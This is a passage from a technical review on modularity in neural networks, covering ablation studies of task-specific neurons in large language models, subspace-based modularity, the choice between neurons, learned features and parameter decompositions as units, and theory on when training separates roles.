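Han and colleagues applied attribution patching to much larger networks. They used 46 tasks: 8 on language (such as subject-verb agreement), 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats) and 9 on social reasoning (such as how someone feels after losing a competition). The six models were Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (32 and 72 billion), OLMo 2 (32 billion), Llama 3.1 (70 billion) and Mistral Large (123 billion). For each task, they kept only problems that the model solved in both the original and the altered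 version. They then selected the 0.1 per cent of MLP units with the highest scores, or between 1,311 and 2,523 units.

The experiment ablated one task's units while the model worked on another task, replacing their activations with those from an altered version of the problem. A model working out 86 + 15, for example, would get the activations for 86 + 16 in those units only. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

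| Domain of the ablated units | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Over all pairs of tasks, the average loss was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. Formal reasoning has the most influence on the within-domain average because it accounts for 380 of the 580 pairs. Weighting each domain equally lowers that average to 19.1 points. The difference between within-domain and cross-domain losses is statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning, and within-domain losses were much larger in all six models.

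An activation from the altered problem is uninformative and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with mean ablation and zero ablation. Each cell below shows the loss within the domain, then in other domains.

| Domain | Altered problem | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
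| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The pattern held for all three replacements, but the size of the effect varied. When the replacement only removed the information the selected units carried, accuracy on physical reasoning fell by less than 4 points. These units can affect the model's answers, but the model mostly doesn't need them to answer correctly.

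### From separable neurons to a modular architecture

Han and colleagues conclude that language models develop the same modular organisation as the human brain. That is a stronger claim than saying tasks in different domains have different top-scoring units.

The overlap between tasks is one reason for caution. The average Jaccard index was 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for two tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, an index of 12.9 per cent means that two tasks share only about 23 per cent of their selected units, which doesn't look like one module serving a whole domain. The domains are not fully separate either, since the index of 3.0 per cent between them is well above the 0.05 per cent or so expected for two random sets of this size.

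The separation also weakens as the sets grow. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5 per cent of units, tasks in the same domain overlapped only 1.4 times as much as tasks in different domains, down from 4.3 times. This is partly because large sets have to overlap more, but ablation showed the same trend. In the Qwen model, removing the top 5 per cent lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points outside it, averaged over the four domains. Seriously damaging an ability requires removing units well beyond the most specific ones, and the damage to other domains is then more than a third of the intended damage.

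A list of units for a task may also fail to describe most of the individual problems in it. Li and Subramani selected the top 10 per cent of parts separately for each example of a task, then kept those that recurred in at least half the examples. The recurring parts made up a median of 88.6 per cent of an example's set when the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9 per cent when they were single MLP units. The ablations described earlier showed that these few recurring units are still specific to their task, but most units that score highly on one addition problem do not score highly on most others. Han and colleagues add up scores over all the examples of a task, which hides this variation.

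The overlap might instead come from the task format. Seven of the nine physical tasks share one template, in which two solved examples precede the new case, and the model may simply process the template with the same units each time. Han and colleagues ran the same prompts through GPT-2, a small model that can do the language tasks but fails the reasoning tasks, and found little separation among the three reasoning domains. This rules out the prompts alone as the cause. The template could still have an effect in a model that can use solved examples. GPT-2 is a weak test of that, because it mostly ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a reasoning problem.

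The researchers also replied by comparing their results with the meanings of the prompts. Grouping the tasks by their units matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best grouping by prompt similarity scored 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted more overlap after the researchers controlled for sentence similarity, though much less strongly than when they controlled for cruder measures of similarity.

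Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, varied the format and the task separately. In five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, they selected the top 2.5 per cent of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks for each of ten tasks. Arithmetic in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and arithmetic in words ("two times one plus three") used relatively similar connections. Calculating an expression and spelling out the same expression did not, so the required operation mattered more than the vocabulary.

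Kisako and colleagues also tested whether one task's connections could support another task. They ran the model on a normal problem from the second task, but every connection outside the first task's set carried its value from an altered problem. The score was the share of the model's normal preference for the right answer that remained. Arithmetic connections gave little support to grammar tasks, and vice versa. There was no support even between two tasks that both involve working out a structure, finding the first operation in "6 + 2 * 5" and finding the head word of a short phrase. They warn that a small overlap does not prove independence, because a few shared connections may matter a lot to both tasks.

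The choice of domains is harder to defend, because Han and colleagues took the four domains from research on human brain networks and acknowledge that no one has measured brain responses to many of the specific tasks. Their significance tests compare these domains with random labels, and any sensible grouping of similar tasks would do better than random. The clustering is more independent evidence because it did not use the labels, but the researchers set the number of groups to four. Arithmetic and code might form separate modules under a finer division. The results support the claim that related tasks share important units more than unrelated tasks do, but they don't establish how many modules there are.

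### Modules that lie across neurons

All the tests on language models so far look for modules made of whole units or larger parts. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that two functions can be separate even if every unit takes part in both. They treat a layer's activations as a vector h, multiply it by a matrix Q, and divide the result into three blocks:

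Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

Block z_A should support function A, z_B should support function B, and z_rest holds everything else. The restrictions on Q define three levels of modularity.

- **Unit modularity:** Q may only reorder the units, so A and B must occupy different units.
- **Orthogonal modularity:** Q may rotate the activations, which preserves lengths and angles. A and B must occupy perpendicular subspaces, meaning perpendicular sets of directions.
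- **Linear modularity:** Q may be any invertible matrix that does not stretch some directions too much more than others. The subspaces no longer have to be perpendicular.

Each level includes the one before it. Suppose function A depends on a number a, function B depends on a number b, and two units have the activations a + b and a − b. Both units serve both functions, but a rotation by 45 degrees puts a on one axis and b on the other. If the activations are instead a + b and b, no rotation can separate a and b, because the directions that isolate them are not perpendicular. An invertible matrix still can, by subtracting the second activation from the first to recover a.

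Saha and colleagues score a separation by ablating each block and computing a double dissociation index. The index is the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of the two side effects, or zero if that difference is negative. In one experiment, recurrent networks reported either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, with 87 per cent accuracy on both. Ablating the motion subspace lowered accuracy by 36 points on motion and 4 on colour, while ablating the colour subspace lowered it by 31 points on colour and 3 on motion. The index is therefore about 0.31 − 0.04 = 0.27. Reordering or rotating the units gave an index near zero, so these networks were modular only at the linear level.

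In vision and language models, the researchers trained Q on examples that shared one property but not another, then checked which examples lay closest together in each subspace, without ablating anything. For images, the properties were content (the scene) and style (how it was painted). Sentences that shared semantics had the same meaning in different words, and sentences that shared syntax had the same grammatical template with different words. Each score below is the right subspace's success rate at finding a match minus the other subspace's, divided by the right subspace's rate. A score of 0 means the two subspaces do equally well, and 1 means the other subspace never finds a match.

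| Level | Content (Swin-Base) | Style (Swin-Base) | Syntax (GPT-2 XL) | Semantics (GPT-2 XL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Reordering units barely separated the properties in these two models, while the more flexible maps separated them to very different degrees. The content score of 0.31 indicates a lot of leakage, because searches in the style subspace still returned images with the same content 69 per cent as often as searches in the content subspace. The three levels ranked similarly in most of the other vision models, but in the ResNet family even the linear maps separated content from style poorly.

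### Whether a flexible search finds separation anywhere

A matrix for a layer of 1,000 units has a million adjustable entries, so it might produce two neat subspaces whatever the network does. Saha and colleagues tested this with several controls. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled targets. Shuffling the content and style labels also brought the scores for images close to zero.

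The search also failed, as it should, to separate tasks that shared most of their computation. In another set of recurrent networks, such pairs included comparing two stimuli with and without a delay, and even the best linear map gave these pairs an index of at most 0.05. The search could not separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's identity either, as one would expect, because the content determines the identity.

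These controls are convincing for the recurrent networks, where ablation shows that behaviour depends on the subspaces. They are weaker for vision and language. If two properties can each be read from the activations by a different linear formula, an invertible matrix can usually put them on different axes, whether or not the network uses them separately. Shuffling the labels doesn't test for this problem, because no linear formula can read shuffled labels from the activations. Nor does good prediction show that a network depends on a direction. In the motion and colour networks, single directions predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals well, but ablating any one of them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues require a double dissociation under ablation to show separate functions. By that standard, the results on style and syntax are so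 far only evidence that the information is separable.

### Assigning roles to neurons

A designer who assigns a role to a group of neurons is aiming for unit modularity, the strictest of the three levels, which ordinary training sometimes produces. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on eleven tasks. When the activation function was softplus, a smooth version of the function that turns negative values into zero, they could separate two unrelated tasks by units alone, with an index of 0.59. With tanh, which squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1, assigning units to tasks in the same way gave an index of zero, while a linear map reached 0.47. The activation function therefore affects whether neurons are a natural unit for assigning roles. A designer could also reserve a subspace instead of a set of neurons, and remove it later by applying Q, setting one block to zero and reversing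 Q.

Reserving neurons for an ability does not stop the network from also learning it elsewhere. In the networks that learned addition twice, removing one adder left the other intact. A designer who wants all addition to go through one module has to route it there, then check for copies by removing the module and testing addition on every kind of input.

Some of a network's capacity should probably be left out of every module. In the motion and colour networks, ablating everything outside the two assigned subspaces lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87 to about 72 per cent. Assigning this shared capacity to one module would make it harder to remove that module without harming the other task.

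## Choosing the unit: neurons, learned features or pieces of the weights

The networks that Saha and colleagues trained on motion and colour had two separable functions, but no way of dividing the neurons into groups separated those functions. Whether a network counts as modular can therefore depend on the unit being grouped. The main candidates are single neurons, the features that a sparse autoencoder learns from a layer's activations, and pieces of the weights.

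Designers have fewer units to choose from than investigators. Before training, a network has no learned features, and its random weights contain no mechanisms to take apart. Its neurons, attention heads and layers already exist, so a designer can reserve neurons 1 to 100 for French and later delete them by setting their activations to zero. A designer could reserve a subspace instead, but the nonlinear function in a layer acts on each neuron separately, so it usually mixes a rotated subspace with its surroundings while keeping a block of neurons separate. Imposed partitions therefore nearly always group neurons or whole layers, and they can separate functions cleanly only if individual neurons can.

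### The case against neurons

In a paper on superposition, the AI company Anthropic (2022) reported that neurons in large language models rarely seem to match clean features. Anthropic (2023) later wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Its researchers had scored neurons and learned features in a one-layer language model for interpretability, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median learned feature scored 12.

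Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes. One is that the features lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. A rotation can separate such features, but it can't separate features in superposition, because they outnumber the neurons.

Learned features have faults too. An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly, so some of the network's computation is left in an unexplained error term. A larger autoencoder may also split one broad feature into several narrow ones. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that even perfect features would leave the weights hard to interpret. Features in different layers are connected through the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than there are features, so the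 calculated weight between two features can be large even if they never interact on real text.

A direction may not have a fixed role either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The same vector steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered well for one task but, when summed, steered for an unrelated one.

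### Small circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier work on circuits should have compared learned features with neuron activations instead of with the entries of the MLP block's output. An MLP block expands its input into a long list of neuron activations, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result into a shorter output. Nothing acts on the entries of that output one at a time, so there is no particular reason to expect the network's features to line up with them.

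The researchers tested both choices in Llama 3.1 8B, on sentences where the verb has to agree with its subject. For each of four sentence templates they scored the parts on 300 pairs of sentences, took the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. Their main measure was

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one. m(circuit) is that preference with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, and m(nothing) is the preference with every part under study mean-ablated. If the preference is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.8 with only the circuit left, faithfulness is 0.95. Completeness uses the same formula with the circuit ablated and the rest intact, so a perfect circuit scores 0. The two measures correspond to sufficiency and necessity.

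Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features under the older scoring method, integrated gradients, which averages the slope of m at several points between the two sentences. Its replacement, RelP, treats the nonlinear parts of the model as linear near the actual input and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the autoencoders.

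This removes one practical reason for preferring learned features. But a small circuit only shows that a task needs few neurons, and each of the 200 neurons may serve other functions in other sentences.

### Whether most neurons have one job

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, made the broader claim that most neurons have one main job. Cammarata had helped find an early textbook example of superposition, an image circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into dog neurons. The essay calls that example a misreading, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from the dog neurons.

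Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing of jobs to their growth during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

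The essay also re-examines InceptionV1, an older image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After changes to the architecture that kept the model size and training data the same, Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Smaller versions used coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things in one neuron.

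Cammarata warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single function. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These weak responses matter more to an engineer trying to remove a topic completely than to someone trying to name the neuron.

In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On each token they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the experts the router chose, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then clustered these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others, though some were genuinely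 polysemantic.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. With this description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy test, because even a vague description of a neuron that responds to Colorado would be enough to pass it. Simulating the neuron's activations token by token is harder. When the researchers ablated a neuron and substituted simulated activations, they undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a substitution could undo.

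### How far the result extends

The 92.2 per cent figure comes from one model, and the researchers did not alter its shared expert, which processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. The table shows the four families of dense models, which have no experts.

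| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need more neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total, down from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3. This is compatible with the circuits of 200 neurons, because Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that switch the model from one verb form to another, while the loss depends on everything the model has to get right about the next token.

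A neuron inside an expert may look selective because it receives only the tokens that the router sends there. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. This may not be true of the Goodfire model, whose router depends much less on token identity.

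*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to get round its safety training. A description that holds on ordinary text may fail on these inputs, and unexpected abilities are most likely to show up there.

### What a neuron adds to the output

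The early studies mostly described neurons by what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead look at what neurons output. When an MLP neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap translated these vectors into words using the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change inside the model alters its later output, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add enough noise to corrupt this average, and built a version of the lens that mostly discards them.

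Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs but has one function when judged by its output. An engineer who wants a module for cybersecurity would still have trouble deciding whether to include it, because deleting it could also damage an answer about the Bible. The figure of 1 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the other 99 per cent of neurons would fit neatly into modules defined by subject.

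Neurons can still be useful even if they don't fit such modules. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers selected neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons were generally better than keyword search at detection but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. At steering, they were about as effective as trained methods.

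### Splitting the weights

Csordás and colleagues looked for modules among individual weights. Parameter decomposition divides each weight into parts, so two mechanisms can share a single weight.

A layer with inputs x and y and outputs 3x + y and x + 3y can be written as the sum of two pieces. The first computes 2(x + y) and adds it to both outputs. The second computes x − y, adds it to the first output and subtracts it from the second. If every input in the training data has either x = y or x = −y, each input needs only one of the pieces, and switching off the other doesn't change the outputs. No grouping of the four weights gives this result, because every weight belongs partly to both pieces.

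If one of the two inputs is always zero instead, a different split is better, with one piece that reads only x and another that reads only y. The weights are the same in both cases, so a decomposition describes a network together with the data someone ran through it. The worry about unusual texts therefore applies to decompositions as well as to descriptions of neurons.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the attribution-based version in January 2025. Each component is a full list of numbers, one for every parameter of the network. Three losses train the components:

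- **Faithfulness** is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the network's actual parameters.
- **Minimality** has two steps. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much every component matters to the output. It then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring components and penalises any difference from the original output.
- **Simplicity** penalises active components that involve more layers, or more independent directions within a layer, than they need.

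The method recovered the mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors, as checked against mechanisms that were already known. One network stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers.

It was hard to scale. Every component took as much memory as the whole network, the right value of k is usually unknown, and gradient estimates of importance are often poor.

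### Learning which pieces an input needs

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a stochastic version of the method that uses smaller pieces. Each piece, called a subcomponent, is a rank-one part of a single weight matrix. It computes one weighted sum of the inputs and uses it to scale a fixed pattern over the outputs. Both pieces in the example above are subcomponents. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can represent mechanisms in superposition.

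Small trained networks replace the gradient estimates and the choice of k. For each input, they predict the importance g of every subcomponent, from 0 (the network doesn't need it) to 1 (it does). The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between off and on. One loss penalises changes in the network's output under these random masks, with an extra term that masks one layer at a time. Another is the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, for a fixed positive power p, which pushes the importances down. The faithfulness loss stays as before.

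The partial, random ablation keeps the method from splitting one real mechanism into many narrow copies, each tailored to a few inputs, with only one counted as important at a time. Random masks leave the other copies partly active, which makes the output wrong. The stochastic version recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy models and in two harder ones where the attribution-based method had failed in practice.

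Random masks can still miss a damaging combination. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added masks chosen to do as much harm as possible. Suppose piece A adds 3 to an output and piece B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing one does, so both have to count as important. The adversarial version searches for such cases by using gradients to adjust the masks of supposedly unimportant pieces until the output is as wrong as possible. Its full loss is

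L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

The β's set how much each term counts. The first two terms penalise errors under adversarial and random masks, and the third keeps the importances low. The last term limits the remainder, which is the part of the original weights that the subcomponents do not account for.

The frequency term encourages splitting subcomponents that do unrelated jobs. Suppose one subcomponent does two such jobs, each on 1,000 tokens. Splitting it in two would not reduce the importance term, since the total is 2,000 uses either way. The frequency term multiplies each subcomponent's uses by log₂(1 + uses), which gives about 21,900 for the combined subcomponent and 19,900 for the two separate ones together, so the split lowers the loss.

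### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial version to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 ended up in use. Processing a token required 205 on average. The next table shows how well the model predicted text with the rest removed. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had reached the same loss.

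| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones ablated by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 subcomponents thus preserve much of the model's behaviour but lose most of what it learned in the later part of training. The decomposition also withstands only a short search for harmful masks. The divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but they call the decomposition "clearly not at all robust" at 160 steps.

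The decomposition did better on other checks. When the number of available subcomponents was increased eightfold, the number in use stayed at 6,500 to 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders, which learn sparse features to imitate MLP blocks, used more features whenever more were available. The decomposition also gave a more accurate reconstruction than transcoders for the same number of active parts, although this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both for the same objective.

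### What each account would call a module

If neurons are the unit, a module is a set of neurons, and an engineer removes it by setting them to zero. If learned features are the unit, a module is a set of directions, which the engineer has to subtract from the activations every time the network runs. In parameter decomposition, a module is a group of subcomponents that the network needs on the same inputs, and subtracting them from the weights removes the module permanently. Bushnaq and colleagues give a procedure for forming such groups but rarely used it, because subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own.

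The accounts conflict on attention. In the second layer of the small transformer, every subcomponent that determines where the model attends spanned multiple heads. One pair was active on nearly every token and directed attention in several heads at once to the most recent tokens. A partition of attention heads, such as Wang's five communities in GPT-2, could split a mechanism like this.

Neurons may come closer to matching mechanisms in MLP blocks. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026), who worked on the adversarial method, expects features to share directions in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. One reason is that the method found fewer MLP subcomponents than neurons. In the same second layer, 848 subcomponents were in use, 386 in attention and 462 in the MLP block, which has 3,072 neurons. So few mechanisms would not need to share neurons.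 However, the count doesn't show that each mechanism has its own neurons, since one subcomponent can write to hundreds of them.

The "John" neuron shows how the accounts could differ even where neurons are fairly clean. Treated as a neuron, it is one unit and has to go into one module. A parameter decomposition could split its incoming weights into one piece that responds to the context of password cracking and another that responds to the context of the Gospels. The two pieces add up to a single rank-one matrix, so only the frequency term would favour the split. An engineer could then delete the cybersecurity piece and keep the biblical one. A designer who assigns whole neurons before training would instead have to give each subject its own neuron for "John".

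## When training separates roles by itself and when it mixes them

In some networks, ordinary training comes close to giving each subject its own neurons, so designers have less need to assign roles. In others, it mixes unrelated roles. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, separates roles only if doing so lowers the loss, speeds up learning, or reduces a penalty that the designer has added.

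### Why sharing can pay

Suppose a layer has a single unit to carry two features, a and b. Each feature is 1 on a fraction p of the inputs and 0 on the rest, independently of the other. The network has to output both, and its loss is the squared error. If the unit carries only a, the network gets a exactly right, but its best output for b is always the average, p. The average loss is then p(1 − p). Alternatively, the unit can carry a − b, and later weights can convert positive values to a and negative values to b. The network then makes mistakes only when both features are present, because the unit is at 0 and the network misses both. The average loss in this case is 2p².

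With p = 0.1, the dedicated unit has an error of 0.09 and the shared unit has an error of 0.02. With p = 0.5, the errors are 0.25 and 0.5, so the dedicated unit is better. The two are equal at p = 1/3. Sharing is therefore better when features are rare enough that they rarely occur together, which is superposition on the smallest possible scale. A second unit would remove the advantage of sharing, since the network could then represent both features without error.

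Sharing can speed up learning even when a network has plenty of units. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied networks of ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. The networks had to list an object's properties, some of which were the same in all three contexts while others depended on the context. The trained networks behaved like a set of pathways in which each context-dependent pathway was active in two contexts. A fully separated network would instead have one pathway for the common properties and one for each context. The shared context-dependent pathways also produce wrong answers, which the other pathways learn to cancel.

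Jarvis and colleagues conclude that networks learn this arrangement because it lowers the loss fastest. A pathway that is active in two contexts learns from the examples in both. In a simpler task with two possible solutions, they calculated how long each would take to learn, and the network consistently learned the faster one. In the object task, adding contexts or layers made the networks reuse units even more. This mixing is a problem when removing one context, because deleting its pathways also deletes corrections used in the other contexts.

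### When separate units are cheaper

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when separation is the better arrangement in a simplified network. Their network is a linear autoencoder. It turns a list of variables s into activities z = W_in s + b_in, and a second linear step has to recover s from z exactly. Activities cannot be negative, which is true of the firing rates of real neurons and of ReLU units. The network has more units than variables, so nothing forces them to share. The best code is the one that minimises

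⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

The first term penalizes the energy used by activity, averaged over the data, and the second penalizes the weights. Dorrell and colleagues call a code modular if each unit depends on at most one variable.

Whether training separates two variables or mixes them depends on the penalty on activity, because rotating a modular code leaves the penalty on weights unchanged. Each unit needs a constant large enough to keep its activity from going below zero, and that constant adds to the activity penalty on every input. If two variables reach their lowest values together, a unit that adds them needs a constant that covers both at once. If they never do, a smaller constant is enough, and mixing the variables may give a lower penalty than separating them.

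The best code is modular if and only if the following holds for every set of weights w that mixes at least two variables:

(min w·s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

Each minimum is over the data. Every variable has mean zero, and its sign is chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The left side is the energy of a unit that mixes the variables with weights w, and the right side is the energy of separate units that carry the same variables at the same strength. Both sides leave out the part they share. The strength of the weight penalty, λ, does not appear, so it makes no difference.

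### Two variables, worked through

Two example datasets each have two variables, x and y, and four equally common points. In the "corners" dataset, the points are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In the "cross" dataset, they are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so x and y are never both at an extreme.

The separate code has activities x + 1 and y + 1, and the mixed code has activities 0.71(x + y) + c and 0.71(x − y) + c. The factor 0.71, the square root of one half, gives both codes the same weight penalty. The constant c has to be 1.41 for the corners but only 0.71 for the cross. The network can recover x and y exactly from either code. The table gives the mean squared activity, summed over the two units.

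| Dataset | Separate code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | 4 | 6 |
| Cross | 3 | 2 |

The condition gives the same result. With w = (1, 1), the lowest value of x + y for the corners is −2, so the left side is 4, which exceeds the right side, 1 + 1 = 2. For the cross, the lowest value is −1, so the left side is only 1 and the condition fails.

If x and y take all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1 equally often, the best code is modular. Removing a single corner can be enough to change that. If (−1, −1) never occurs, the condition for modularity fails, because its left side is 1.28 and its right side is 1.53 once the variables are centred again.

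Correlation matters much less. If x and y are equal on 99 per cent of inputs but all four corners still occur, separate units are still better. This result depends on requiring the network to recover every input exactly, however rare. When Dorrell and colleagues let the network trade some accuracy for lower penalties, it ignored very rare combinations.

### How far the theory carries over

Dorrell and colleagues tested the theory's broad predictions in nonlinear networks. In one task, a ReLU network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied there. When the two answers were independent, the hidden units separated them. Removing corner combinations from the data mixed the units far more than removing combinations along the diagonal, and more than adding a correlation of comparable strength that left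 every combination possible. The same pattern appeared in a nonlinear autoencoder, a network that learned to compress realistic images, and recurrent networks that learned to imitate other networks.

These results support the rule about corners, but only for networks trained with similar penalties. Without the penalties and the ban on negative activity, the units in the pixel task did not separate even independent answers. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* describes a related failure in networks trained to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. After ordinary training, the networks mixed the inputs in early layers and unmixed them later. Adding fixed-size noise to the units didn't help. In a network with one hidden layer, such noise has the same effect as a penalty on squared weights, which a rotation leaves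 unchanged. Noise that grew with a unit's activity did separate the functions, but the training data required rose exponentially with the number of functions.

The recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues separated two tasks by neuron with softplus, but not with tanh. By one measure, 74 per cent of the softplus units specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30 per cent of the tanh units. Preventing negative activity may also explain this result, since softplus is never negative, but the two activation functions differ in other ways too.

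Starting weights can matter more than the activation function, and can lead the same architecture trained on the same data to divide its work differently. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, trained "student" networks to copy a fixed "teacher" network. Earlier work had found that students with S-shaped activation functions assign individual units to individual teacher units, while ReLU students spread the work across units. By choosing the starting weights, they produced the opposite result. They explain this using a linear network with two hidden units. A unit learns faster if its outgoing weight is large compared with its incoming weights, and the difference between their squares stays constant throughout training. If one unit finishes learning before the other has made much progress, it learns the whole task.

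A unit can also seem to respond to a mixture of variables because the investigator has overlooked the one it follows. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit followed one object. An investigator who knew of only two objects would have concluded that the units for the third responded to a mixture of the other two.

### Networks that have modules but do not use them well

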